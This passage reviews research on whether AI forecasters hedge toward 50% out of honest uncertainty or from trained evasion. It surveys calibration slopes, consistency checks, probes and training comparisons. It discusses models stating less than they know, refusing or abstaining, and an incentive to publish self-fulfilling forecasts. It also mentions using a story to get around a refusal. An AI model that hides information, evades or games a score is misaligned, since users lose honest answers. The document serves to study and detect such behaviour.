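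A story can get around a refusal, but it also makes one outcome sound certain instead of giving a probability. Researchers could estimate the probability by counting how often each winner appears across many stories, but training on human preferences tends to concentrate a model's answers on its most common one. If 95 stories out of 100 have the same winner, that winner's actual chance could be much lower than 95%.

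### Prompts that demand a number

Researchers usually prevent refusals by forbidding them in the prompt. One common prompt, from Halawi and colleagues' 2024 forecasting system, includes the instruction "You MUST give a probability estimate between 0 and 1 UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES." A model that can't answer is instructed to give the base rate.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested this prompt against a plain request for a percentage. On 100 ForecastBench questions that settled in December 2024, it made the Brier score 0.006 worse, a difference that chance could easily explain. It also produced hardly any more usable answers than the other prompts in the experiment, because few models were refusing without it.

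The team's larger experiment compared 38 prompts on four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two versions of Claude 3.5. Of 15,200 requested forecasts, 419 were missing, and 38% of those came from a single prompt that allowed models to abstain if they thought they couldn't forecast the question. Models abstained about 40% of the time under that prompt, while fewer than 2% of forecasts were missing under the others. One sentence in a prompt can therefore change how often the same models give a forecast. Schoenegger and colleagues left the missing answers out of their scores.

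Most forecasts were fairly close to 50%, but how close depended on the wording of the request. The table gives the average distance from 50%, in percentage points, and the estimated change in Brier score compared with the plain request.

| Addition to the prompt | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 13.7 | 0.000 |
| Start from the base rate | 15.9 | −0.011 |
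| Imagine 100 similar cases | 15.2 | −0.014 |
| Reason step by step | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Propose several answers, then choose | 17.5 | +0.033 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 | +0.030 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant in the main analysis. The Bayesian prompt and step-by-step reasoning both made forecasts bolder. The Bayesian prompt also made them less accurate, but there was no sign that step-by-step reasoning did. The warning about overconfidence had almost no effect on boldness or accuracy, so being asked for caution does not explain why these models are cautious.

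The scores suggest that the models weren't hedging, even though their forecasts were this close to 50%. Across all the prompts, the average squared distance from 50% was about 0.042 and the average Brier score was about 0.216. By the formula used earlier for the simulated worlds, the best uniform correction would have multiplied every distance by about 0.9, moving the forecasts slightly toward 50%. With only 100 questions, that is indistinguishable from no correction. The models mostly lacked information about these questions, many of which were about whether a price or temperature would be higher a week later.

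One prompt did seem to pull forecasts toward 50%. Superforecasters wrote it for ForecastBench. It asks for odds, then related events that would change those odds, then a final answer. The average forecast under this prompt was 50%, compared with averages of 41.5% to 44.8% for individual models across all prompts. Its Brier score was 0.023 worse than the plain request's. Working through conditions that make an event more or less likely may lead a model to give both sides equal weight.

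Dai and colleagues used the "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" instruction again in 2026, with seven models and 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The forecasts were overconfident, with Brier scores ranging from 0.146 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.185 for Qwen3-8B. Since 83% of the events didn't happen, using the base-rate fallback on every question, with the correct rate of 17%, would have scored 0.141, better than all seven models. The models had no news search, which gave them more reason to use the fallback.

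Falling back on the base rate also makes evasion harder to study, because it is harder to recognize than a refusal. When a model answers 17%, a researcher can't tell whether it weighed the evidence or defaulted to the base rate.

Praising one style of answer in a prompt can have a larger effect than a warning. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, found that praising caution led GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to hedge more and make fewer confident errors, while praising competence led to shorter and riskier answers. They tested one model and did not test forecasts, so the result shows only that a model's willingness to commit can depend on what a prompt seems to reward.

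### Whether the words match the numbers

A model can have a good probability and still describe it badly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested only how nine models put probabilities they were given into words. Each model saw 100 numbers, presented as the output of another prediction system, and chose one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". It also chose a phrase for how certain the prediction was, based on the spread of the numbers. The researchers varied the probability, the spread and the subject, which ranged from cancer and floods to restaurant recommendations.

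The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input. But they often used phrases out of order, for example by calling one probability "likely" and a higher one "unlikely". They were considerably worse at describing certainty than likelihood. Changing only the subject could also change the results. When the researchers supplied the exact probability and a measure of its certainty, the subject mattered less but the phrases still didn't match the probabilities, so the models' difficulty was in choosing words rather than reading the data.

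This study's calibration measure concerns order and penalizes models for leaving some phrases unused. A model that described everything between 30% and 70% as "about as likely as not" could lose points for using few phrases, even if each was reasonable. Most of the models tested were also small, although the study did include GPT-5.4.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also review earlier work that points in both directions. Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models use little hedging language because they favour sounding helpful and decisive. Jackson and colleagues (2025) found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. If that pattern extends to forecasts, a question about nuclear war would get a vaguer answer than one about a swimming record, even if both events were equally likely and equally far off. Long-range questions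 are often about grave subjects, so researchers could mistake an effect of the subject for an effect of the time horizon.

### Arguments for and against caution

Some people object to precise probabilities for distant events because the precision suggests knowledge that nobody has. A forecast of 37% for a war by 2040 looks like the result of a measurement. Rounding it to 40% would meet part of this objection with little loss of accuracy, since rounding to the nearest ten points adds less than 0.001 to the Brier score on average. But a rounded number still doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A 50% forecast for an election in 2040 could change a lot once the parties choose their candidates, whereas one for a coin toss will stay the same until the coin lands.

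A forecast could include a rating of the model's confidence in the number, but these ratings are not yet informative. Dai and colleagues had models rate their confidence in each probability and found that higher ratings generally did not go with smaller errors. A list of the developments that would change the forecast, and by how much, would be more useful because readers could check it against later events, which they can't do with the phrase "low confidence".

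The scale of AI use is another reason for caution. Errors by a thousand independent advisers largely cancel out, while one model can give the same error to millions of people. Companies therefore have good reason to test forecasts carefully before offering them widely. But scale is a poor reason to hedge, because an answer of 50% would also reach millions of people, and it would mislead them all by 45 points if the true chance were 5%. Refusing to answer avoids that error but sends people to other sources, which may be worse.

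Forecasts can also change the probability of the events they describe, so hedging toward 50% can do harm. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 5% plus half the probability that a widely trusted model publishes, because worried customers withdraw their money. If the model publishes 10%, the chance of failure is 10% and the forecast is correct. If it hedges by publishing 50%, the chance triples to 30%.

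The problem is worse if customers panic all at once. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of failing when the published probability is low and a 99% chance when it is high. Forecasts of 5% and 99% are then both accurate. The expected Brier score is 0.0475 for the first and 0.0099 for the second, so a model optimized only for this score would do better by predicting the failure and thereby causing it. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only when the forecast can't affect the outcome. Refusing to publish a number is reasonable in such a case. Training on past events doesn't create this incentive, because forecasts can't change them.

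One chatbot's answer is unlikely to have such a direct effect on an election or a war many years away. But a widely believed warning could prevent the event by giving governments time to act. The forecast would then look wrong when scored, even though it had been useful.

Despite these reasons for caution, people often need a number to make a decision. If a company can spend $1 million to avoid a $20 million loss from a war, the spending pays off on average when the chance of war is above 5%. Telling the company that war is "possible" doesn't help, because that could mean 2% or 40%. A list of considerations is more useful, particularly to someone with inside knowledge to add, but whoever asked for the forecast still has to do the hardest part, which is weighing the considerations.

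Many people misread probabilities, as Cerda-Mardini and colleagues point out, and may find words easier to follow. But readers differ over what the words mean. If a model uses "likely" to mean 85% and the reader takes it to mean 60%, the reader's error is the same as if the model had hedged to 60%. Giving the number and the words together reduces that risk, and the model can then add its reasons for anyone who wants to judge them.

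AI forecasters have no track record on ten-year questions, which is a fair reason to distrust their answers. But they can build one only by giving definite probabilities now, with dates and clear criteria, because nobody will be able to score an answer of "it depends" to a question about 2036, even in 2036.

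## Telling honest uncertainty from trained evasion

An AI forecaster that gives 55% to an event a year away may have little relevant information, or it may tend to stay near 50% whatever information it has. If it is honestly uncertain, about 55% of the events it gives 55% happen, and rephrasing the question would not elicit more information. An evasive forecaster could have given a more informative probability.

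A forecast is trained evasion only if the forecaster is hedging and training taught it to hedge. Most tests check only for hedging. To show that training caused it, researchers have to compare the same model before and after a stage of training.

| Test | Honest uncertainty predicts | Trained evasion predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration slope at each horizon | About 1 throughout | Above 1, and rising if hedging grows with distance |
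| Ranking likely events above unlikely ones | Gets worse as information runs out | Better than the flat probabilities suggest |
| Sum over several exclusive outcomes | 100% | More than 100%, if the pull is toward 50% |
| Revisions as the date approaches | No predictable direction | Away from 50%, if hedging grows with distance |
| Other ways of asking | Same information | More information than the stated probability |
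| Same model before and after preference training | Similar slopes | Higher slope afterwards |

### The slope at each horizon

The most direct test compares forecasts with outcomes. Researchers fit a recalibration slope (the multiplier on log odds that best matches what happened) separately for each forecast horizon. In the example of two evenly matched companies, the right forecast for today's leader is 95% at one month and 64% at twelve. If a forecaster reports 90% and 55% instead, the slope at one month is the log odds of 95% divided by the log odds of 90%, or 2.94/2.20, which is about 1.3. At twelve months it is 0.58/0.20, or about 2.9.

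The table also includes an honest forecaster whose information is six months out of date. Ranking is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not, with ties counting as half.

| Forecaster | Forecast, 1 month | Slope | Ranking | Forecast, 12 months | Slope | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and up to date | 95% | 1 | 0.95 | 64% | 1 | 0.64 |
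| Hedging | 90% | 1.3 | 0.95 | 55% | 2.9 | 0.64 |
| Honest but out of date | 74% | 1 | 0.74 | 58% | 1 | 0.58 |

At twelve months, the hedging forecaster and the out-of-date one give almost the same probability. Their slopes differ because the out-of-date forecaster's 58% is right given the information it has. The rise in slope from 1.3 to 2.9 indicates hedging that grows with distance. Raters who penalize visible errors, as in the earlier example with *k* = 3, would teach a similar pattern, with slopes of about 1.4 and 2.1.

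The slope is harder to measure at long range. With 500 independent questions, the hedging forecaster's slope has a standard error of about 0.09 at one month and 0.46 at twelve months. The questions also need to cover both leaders and challengers, because if every forecast in a group is 55%, researchers can't tell a slope that is too high from a general bias toward No.

Random error in the forecasts is a more serious problem, because it can hide hedging completely. If each answer includes a random error of about 10 percentage points and researchers fit a straight line to the probabilities, the honest forecaster's slope falls to 0.95 at one month and 0.66 at twelve, so it seems to grow overconfident with distance. The hedging forecaster's slope at twelve months falls from 2.8 to about 0.6, so it looks overconfident too. Errors this large are realistic, because GPT-5.1's probabilities for an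 event and its opposite typically added up to a total about 22 points away from 100%. Averaging ten answers to each question would raise the hedging forecaster's slope to about 2.0.

Fitting a shift as well as a slope shows which probability a forecaster hedges toward, because the correction leaves that probability unchanged. With a slope of 2 and no shift, it is 50%. With a slope of 2 and a shift of 2.2, it is 10%, which would suggest that the forecaster leans too heavily on a base rate of 10%.

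Researchers can already run this test on ForecastBench's published forecasts, at horizons from a week to a year, if they group the questions by their original deadlines.

### Ranking ability

A forecaster that hedges by the same rule on every question, like the 60/40 forecaster, still ranks events as well as an honest one, while an ignorant forecaster ranks them worse. But even the best forecaster's ranking gets worse with distance, from 0.95 to 0.64 in the example, so a fall in an AI forecaster's ranking ability is weak evidence of ignorance by itself. A better test compares its ranking with that of superforecasters or a market on the same questions. If the AI forecaster ranks events as well as they do but has a slope of 2.9, it is hedging.

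Hedging more on some subjects than others can distort a model's ranking of events by likelihood. If a model pulls its forecasts toward 50% for wars but not for sport, it could rank a war with a 5% chance above a sporting upset with a 20% chance. Researchers should therefore check the ranking within each subject as well as overall.

The test fails if a model answers 50% to every distant question, because its ranking score is 0.5 whether it is ignorant or evasive. Researchers then need another way to find out whether the model had any information.

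### Probabilities that should fit together

Some contradictions in forecasts can be found before the outcomes are known. For example, an event can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2035. Yuan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a forecaster puts one event at 40% and a second event, which can't happen without the first, at 50%. They write that such contradictions are normal for language models, because software queries the model about each event separately. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem with dates. If a candidate is sure to lose, the chances of losing before April and after April should add up to 100%, but models' answers often don't.

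A model may still be hedging even if its probabilities rise with the time horizon, as they should. Suppose it gives an event a 10% chance within one year, 40% within ten and 45% within thirty. These figures imply that if the event has not happened after ten years, its chance in the following twenty is only 5/60, or about 8%. That is about 0.4% a year, compared with 10% in the first year.

Such a steep fall could reflect honest uncertainty about whether the yearly risk is almost zero. Researchers can check by asking the model for the chance of the event between years ten and thirty, assuming it hasn't happened by year ten. If the model gives 35%, its thirty-year forecast should have been 40% + 60% × 35%, or 61%. At least one of its answers is then wrong, and the thirty-year forecast of 45% may have been hedged toward the middle.

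Complementary questions are a surprisingly weak test of hedging. If a model shades 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%, the total is still 100%. With more than two outcomes, shading toward 50% shows up in the total. Suppose exactly one of *n* outcomes will happen, and a forecaster keeps a share *h* of each probability's distance from 50%. The probabilities then add up to

*n*/2 + *h*(1 − *n*/2).

With two possible outcomes (*n* = 2), the probabilities add up to 100% for any amount of hedging *h*. If five companies have true chances of 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of leading a market, a forecaster who moves each one halfway to 50% gives 55%, 35%, 30%, 27.5% and 27.5%, which add up to 175%. If the total rises for more distant dates, the hedging is getting worse.

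Researchers would have to ask about each outcome separately, because a model that sees the full list can adjust its probabilities to total 100%. This may be why Yang and colleagues found that most models in Prophet Arena scored very well on consistency across mutually exclusive outcomes and across chains of events that imply each other. A general bias toward Yes would also push the total above 100%, but it would push the total for an event and its opposite above 100% too. A forecaster who gives each of five companies the base rate of 20% passes the test without any specific information about them.

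### Consistency checks on forecasts for 2028

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) turns ten rules of this kind into an automatic test. Its main measure treats a forecaster's probabilities as prices and calculates the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. A forecaster fails a check if its probabilities are at least as inconsistent as giving two rival parties 50% and 60% chances of winning the same election.

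On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks comparing its forecasts for an event and its opposite, and 56% of those comparing its forecasts for two wordings of the same question. It failed only 27% of the checks in which one event implies another.

In a study by Paleka and colleagues, more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The strongest correlation, 0.92, was for the rule that the chance of *P*, multiplied by the chance of *Q* if *P* happens, should equal the chance of both. But the study covered only a few models, and part of the correlation arises because better models do better on both measures. Adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy certain rules made it more consistent on those rules but not reliably more accurate.

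To test long-range forecasts, Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that settle by the end of 2028 and built 3,000 checks from them. Anyone can run these checks on a new model today. They are useful for finding contradictions, but a constant forecast of 50% satisfies seven of the ten rules behind them. Paleka and colleagues name three of the seven, which cover opposites, rewordings and how evidence should change a forecast on average. The other four cover cases where one event implies another and events joined by "and" or "or". The constant forecast fails the two conditional-probability rules and one that splits an event into two parts that can't both happen.

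The scoring also favours hedging. Giving 89% to an event and 1% to its opposite leaves the total 10 points short of 100%, which gives the trader a guaranteed profit of about 0.057. Moving both numbers halfway to 50% cuts the profit to 0.003, below the threshold of 0.01. A forecaster can pass a check it would otherwise fail just by becoming less informative. A model that hedges more on distant questions could therefore look more consistent on them.

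### Revisions that can be predicted

An honest forecast already equals the average of the forecaster's possible later ones, so its revisions have no predictable direction. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for it by fitting the line

revision = *M* × earlier forecast + constant.

If *M* is zero, high forecasts are no more likely to rise than low ones. If *M* is positive, high forecasts tend to rise and low ones to fall.

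In the example of the two companies, the up-to-date forecaster gives today's leader a 64% chance of leading twelve months from now. Eleven months later, it will give that company either 95% or 5%, and the average of those forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, is still 64%. The hedging forecaster starts at 55% and will later give either 90% or 10%, with a weighted average of about 62.5%. Dividing this expected rise of 7.5 points by the 5 points between its first forecast and 50% gives an *M* of about 1.5.

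This test detects only hedging that changes with the forecast horizon. Suppose the hedging forecaster shrank its forecasts toward 50% by the same proportion at both horizons, reporting 66% at one month and 55% at twelve. Its later forecasts would average 55%, and *M* would be zero. This limitation is a weakness in a general test of honesty, but it suits the question of whether models hedge more on distant events. Researchers could apply the test to forecasts for 2035 before then by asking the same model again each year with updated news. They would have to keep using the same version, because a newer one might hedge differently.

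Random error also distorts this test. A forecast that is too high by chance will probably be lower next time, which makes *M* negative even for an honest forecaster. With random errors of 10 points, the honest forecaster's *M* would be about −0.3, and the hedging forecaster's would fall from 1.5 to −0.5. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this bias in a study of five leading models choosing laboratory experiments, and found that the models still overreacted to new data. Choosing experiments is very different from political forecasting, but the same correction applies.

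He and colleagues measured a different kind of revision, the change in a model's belief from the start to the end of its written reasoning about one question. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated the belief expressed at each stage of the text. On forecasting questions, *M* was positive in all 18 combinations of model and prompt that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and clearly above zero in 15. *M* averaged 0.037 per step, so a belief 20 points above the mean rose about 0.7 points more per step than a belief at the mean. When two copies of a model debated each other instead, *M* showed no clear pattern.

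The researchers call this belief entrenchment. Setups where *M* was further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. Entrenchment counts against the idea that models generally add hedges as they reason, since hedging would pull high beliefs down. But the estimates depend on GPT-4o's reading of the text, and a model could hedge from its first sentence.

Repeating a question with no new information should leave a forecaster's probabilities unchanged on average. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same common-sense question many times in a row, with its earlier answers kept in its context. Its average word probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. Putting five independently generated answers into the prompt removed most of the drift. Stable probabilities can still be uninformative, since a model that always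 answers 50% would show no drift either.

### How much models move when news arrives

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, measured language models' revisions against changes in human forecasts. Their test, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news reports. A model forecasts once as of the question's opening date and again after seeing the news. The researchers compare its change with the Metaculus crowd's change over the same period.

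The models moved their forecasts too little and often failed to move them in the right direction. The best one matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) only 35% of the time. When the researchers asked an 8-billion-parameter model only for the direction, not for probabilities, its match rate rose from 34% to 49%.

Hedging would produce small revisions. A forecaster that halves each probability's distance from 50% also halves its revisions. The better result without numbers also suggests that the models had information their probabilities did not convey. But a model that hardly uses the news will also revise its probabilities too little, and the poor match on direction supports this explanation.

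The design could have exaggerated the problem. The models rated likelihood from 1 to 10, a scale too coarse to show a change of a few percentage points. The paper also describes the human figure as the probability the crowd gave to the outcome that occurred, while the models estimated the chance of Yes. Unless the researchers converted one into the other, a sensible revision on a question that resolved No would count as a move in the wrong direction. All six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

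*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models over a longer period. AI agents received real news day by day from late December 2025 to March 2026 and could revise their forecasts on 330 questions at any time. They named up to five possible answers to each question and gave each answer a probability.

GPT-5.5 did best, with its top answer correct 24.8% of the time. When the researchers asked it each question from scratch, one day before the answer was due, it was correct 31.2% of the time. It had access to nearly the same news in both cases, so it had not fully used that news when revising its answers. Working on one question at a time probably also helped.

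In another experiment, all the agents started from the forecasts of the weakest one. None improved enough to match the score for making no forecast, even though they were told their forecasts were scoring badly. An agent like this would stay near 50% if it started there, even after the news had made the answer fairly clear, so its late forecasts would look hedged. Asking a fresh copy of the model the same question would show whether the agent was anchored to its early forecasts or the model itself hedges.

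Goel and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 as overconfident because it gave 27% of its wrong answers a probability of at least 50%, and GLM 5.1 as conservative because it did so for only 4%. Looking only at wrong answers can mislead, just as looking only at events that happened can. GPT-5.5 gave confident wrong answers to about 21% of all questions and correct answers to another 25%. If nearly all the correct answers were also confident, then more than half of its confident answers were right, which would be compatible with good calibration. GLM 5.1 revised its forecasts least often, so its low probabilities could reflect a lack of up-to-date information.

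### Signals inside the model

If a model has better information than it states, traces of it may be visible in its internal activity. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) looked for these traces with probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained the probes on thousands of forecasts to predict whether the model's answer would prove correct, without changing the model.

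The main model tested was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training in forecasting. It answered open-ended questions and gave each answer a probability of being correct. These probabilities averaged about 50%, but only about 37% of the answers were correct. Answers it rated 93% likely were right 70% of the time, and those it rated 75% likely were right only 44% of the time. The model was overconfident rather than evasive, even though its prompt included an explanation of the Brier score and an instruction to maximize its reward.

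| Model | Ranking: stated confidence | Ranking: probe | Calibration error: stated | Calibration error: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

The probes were better calibrated than stated confidence for all three models. But for the main model, the probe was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so there is no sign that it captured information missing from the stated confidence. The probe was also trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the stated confidence was uncorrected. Platt scaling the stated confidence using the same answers might have worked equally well. In the team's separate test on mathematics, stated confidence corrected in a similar way was slightly better calibrated than the probe for one of the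 two models.

GLM-4.5-Air is a better candidate for a model that knows more than it states. Its probe was clearly better at ranking, even after the researchers removed cases where the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, chance could explain the probe's gain in ranking after they removed similar cases.

The team also tested when a forecast forms. They made a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning section. On 67% of questions in the main test set, its immediate answer matched the one it usually gave after reasoning. Its confidence was also nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and no general shift up or down. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, and when an immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time.

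In this model, then, neither caution nor boldness came from the written reasoning. That matters for tests that rely on reading the reasoning, such as the one in which Bridgewater found o3 lowering a forecast from 98% to 97%. A model may hedge without writing anything about it, or describe a hedge that had little effect on its final number. When Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the smaller model's prompts, 23% of the removals that noticeably changed the forecast left no detectable change in the reasoning.

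A probe can show that information is extractable from a model's activity, but not that the model uses it, let alone that the probe's output is what the model believes. Across experiments that added and removed articles, the probe's output and the stated probability moved in the same direction 84% of the time, but both could have been responding separately to the changed text. Researchers would have stronger evidence if they altered the internal signal directly and the stated probability changed accordingly.

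A probe may also detect superficial features of a question. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would give inconsistent answers to factual questions. In 9 of 11 cases, a simple classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked.

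To study the effect of horizon, researchers could train a probe on resolved questions and apply it to distant ones. If the model stated 55% while the probe estimated 64%, and the gap grew with distance, evasion would be a plausible explanation. But the probe might have learned patterns specific to short-range questions. The main probe's calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.140 on a set of Al Jazeera questions unlike its training data.

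### Changing the format or the reward

An honest forecaster should convey the same belief whether it states a percentage, chooses a phrase or decides whether to bet. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with five Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions, using hypotheses fixed in advance. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, chose one of five phrases to express it, and decided whether to answer or pass. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0.

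The three measures barely agreed, with rank correlations of 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. The models rated their confidence at 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. Answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds, so the models should have answered every time in those cases, but they passed on 27% of them.

The study also found that stated confidence can be well calibrated but convey little. After the researchers corrected each signal for calibration, confidence based on the five phrases had a smaller calibration error than agreement among ten sampled answers, because it stayed near the base rate. Agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so the models' sampled answers contained information that their stated confidence left out.

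A model trained to evade would do this, but so would one that is simply bad at describing its confidence. Agreement among answers also doesn't translate directly to yes-or-no forecasts, because a model can answer "Yes" every time when asked about an event it should put at 60%.

For distant forecasts, pairs of questions would make a better test. Researchers could ask a model which of two events is more likely by 2035, then ask for each probability separately. If it gives both events 50% but consistently picks the same one as more likely, whichever order they come in, its probabilities omit a distinction it can make. The comparison would be most useful for a model whose distant forecasts are all 50%, where the slope and the ranking test both fail. If the chosen events later happen more often than the others, the choices were also informative.

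A similar check is to vary the incentives stated in the prompt. A model's belief about a war in 2035 should not depend on whether the prompt promises a reward for accuracy or a penalty for alarming people. If the penalty moves the model's forecasts toward 50%, the model can hedge in response to pressure. But it may be treating the penalty as an instruction, so the result doesn't show that it was hedging without the penalty.

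### Comparing a model before and after training

To test whether preference training causes hedging, researchers need to compare versions of one model from before and after that training, using the same questions, news and prompt. If the twelve-month slope rises from 1 to 2.9 while the ranking stays the same, preference training caused the hedging. If the slope was already 2.9, the hedging came from an earlier stage, perhaps from training on human writing. If both versions have slopes near 1 but rank events poorly, the model lacks information.

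The comparison is difficult because models without this training often don't follow instructions. Ghosh and colleagues planned to compare the base and tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, but had to abandon the test because the base model used essentially two of the five phrases, the most and the least certain. Showing a base model worked examples might help, but the model could also copy their probabilities. Researchers could give both versions several sets of examples, some with bold forecasts and some with cautious ones, and check whether the difference between the versions persists.

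EvolveCast compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the crowd's direction 35% of the time, against 26% for the ordinary version. This gives little evidence about preference training, because the comparison tests training in reasoning and the ordinary versions had already learned to follow instructions.

### Replaying a simulated world

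All the tests that use outcomes are noisy in the same way, because an event with a 64% chance either happens or doesn't. Replaying each simulated game many times, as Lee and colleagues suggest, would remove most of this noise. If a civilization has more than 25 cities at turn 240 in 256 of 400 replays, the chance was close to 64%, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 48 for a single game. The team has not yet done this.

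With 100 replays for each of 500 questions, the standard error of the hedging forecaster's twelve-month slope would fall from 0.46 to about 0.05. Replays would also average out the effects of unexpected wars. Lee and colleagues suggest showing forecasters reports from several points in the same game, which would let researchers test whether forecast revisions are predictable.

An honest forecast can differ from the replay frequency because the replays start from the complete state of the game, including details that the report leaves out. Suppose a hidden army gives one civilization a 90% chance of winning, but across all games with the same report, civilizations in the same position win 60% of the time. An honest forecaster should say 60%, which would look like hedging if compared with the 90%. Researchers can avoid this mistake by checking whether the replay frequencies average 60% across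 all the questions to which the model answered 60%.

Simpler random processes avoid the problem, because the forecaster can see everything relevant. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) showed language models a series of numbers in which each value keeps a fixed share of the previous value's distance from the average, plus random noise. If that share is 0.5, the best forecast five steps ahead keeps only 3% of the current distance. A forecaster who thinks the share is 0.7 keeps 17%, so the forecast stays much too far from the average. The smaller models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, forecast as if the share were higher than it was, while larger models came close to the true share. These are old models and the forecasts are single numbers, but the same design would work for probabilities any number of steps ahead.

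Neither kind of simulation is likely to trigger a habit that depends on the subject. A model that avoids committing to a forecast about a real war in 2035 might readily predict one between imaginary civilizations. Researchers could describe the same game to one copy of the model as a game and to another as a report on real countries with unfamiliar names. The replay frequencies would be identical, so if only the second copy moved its forecasts toward 50%, the description would be the cause.
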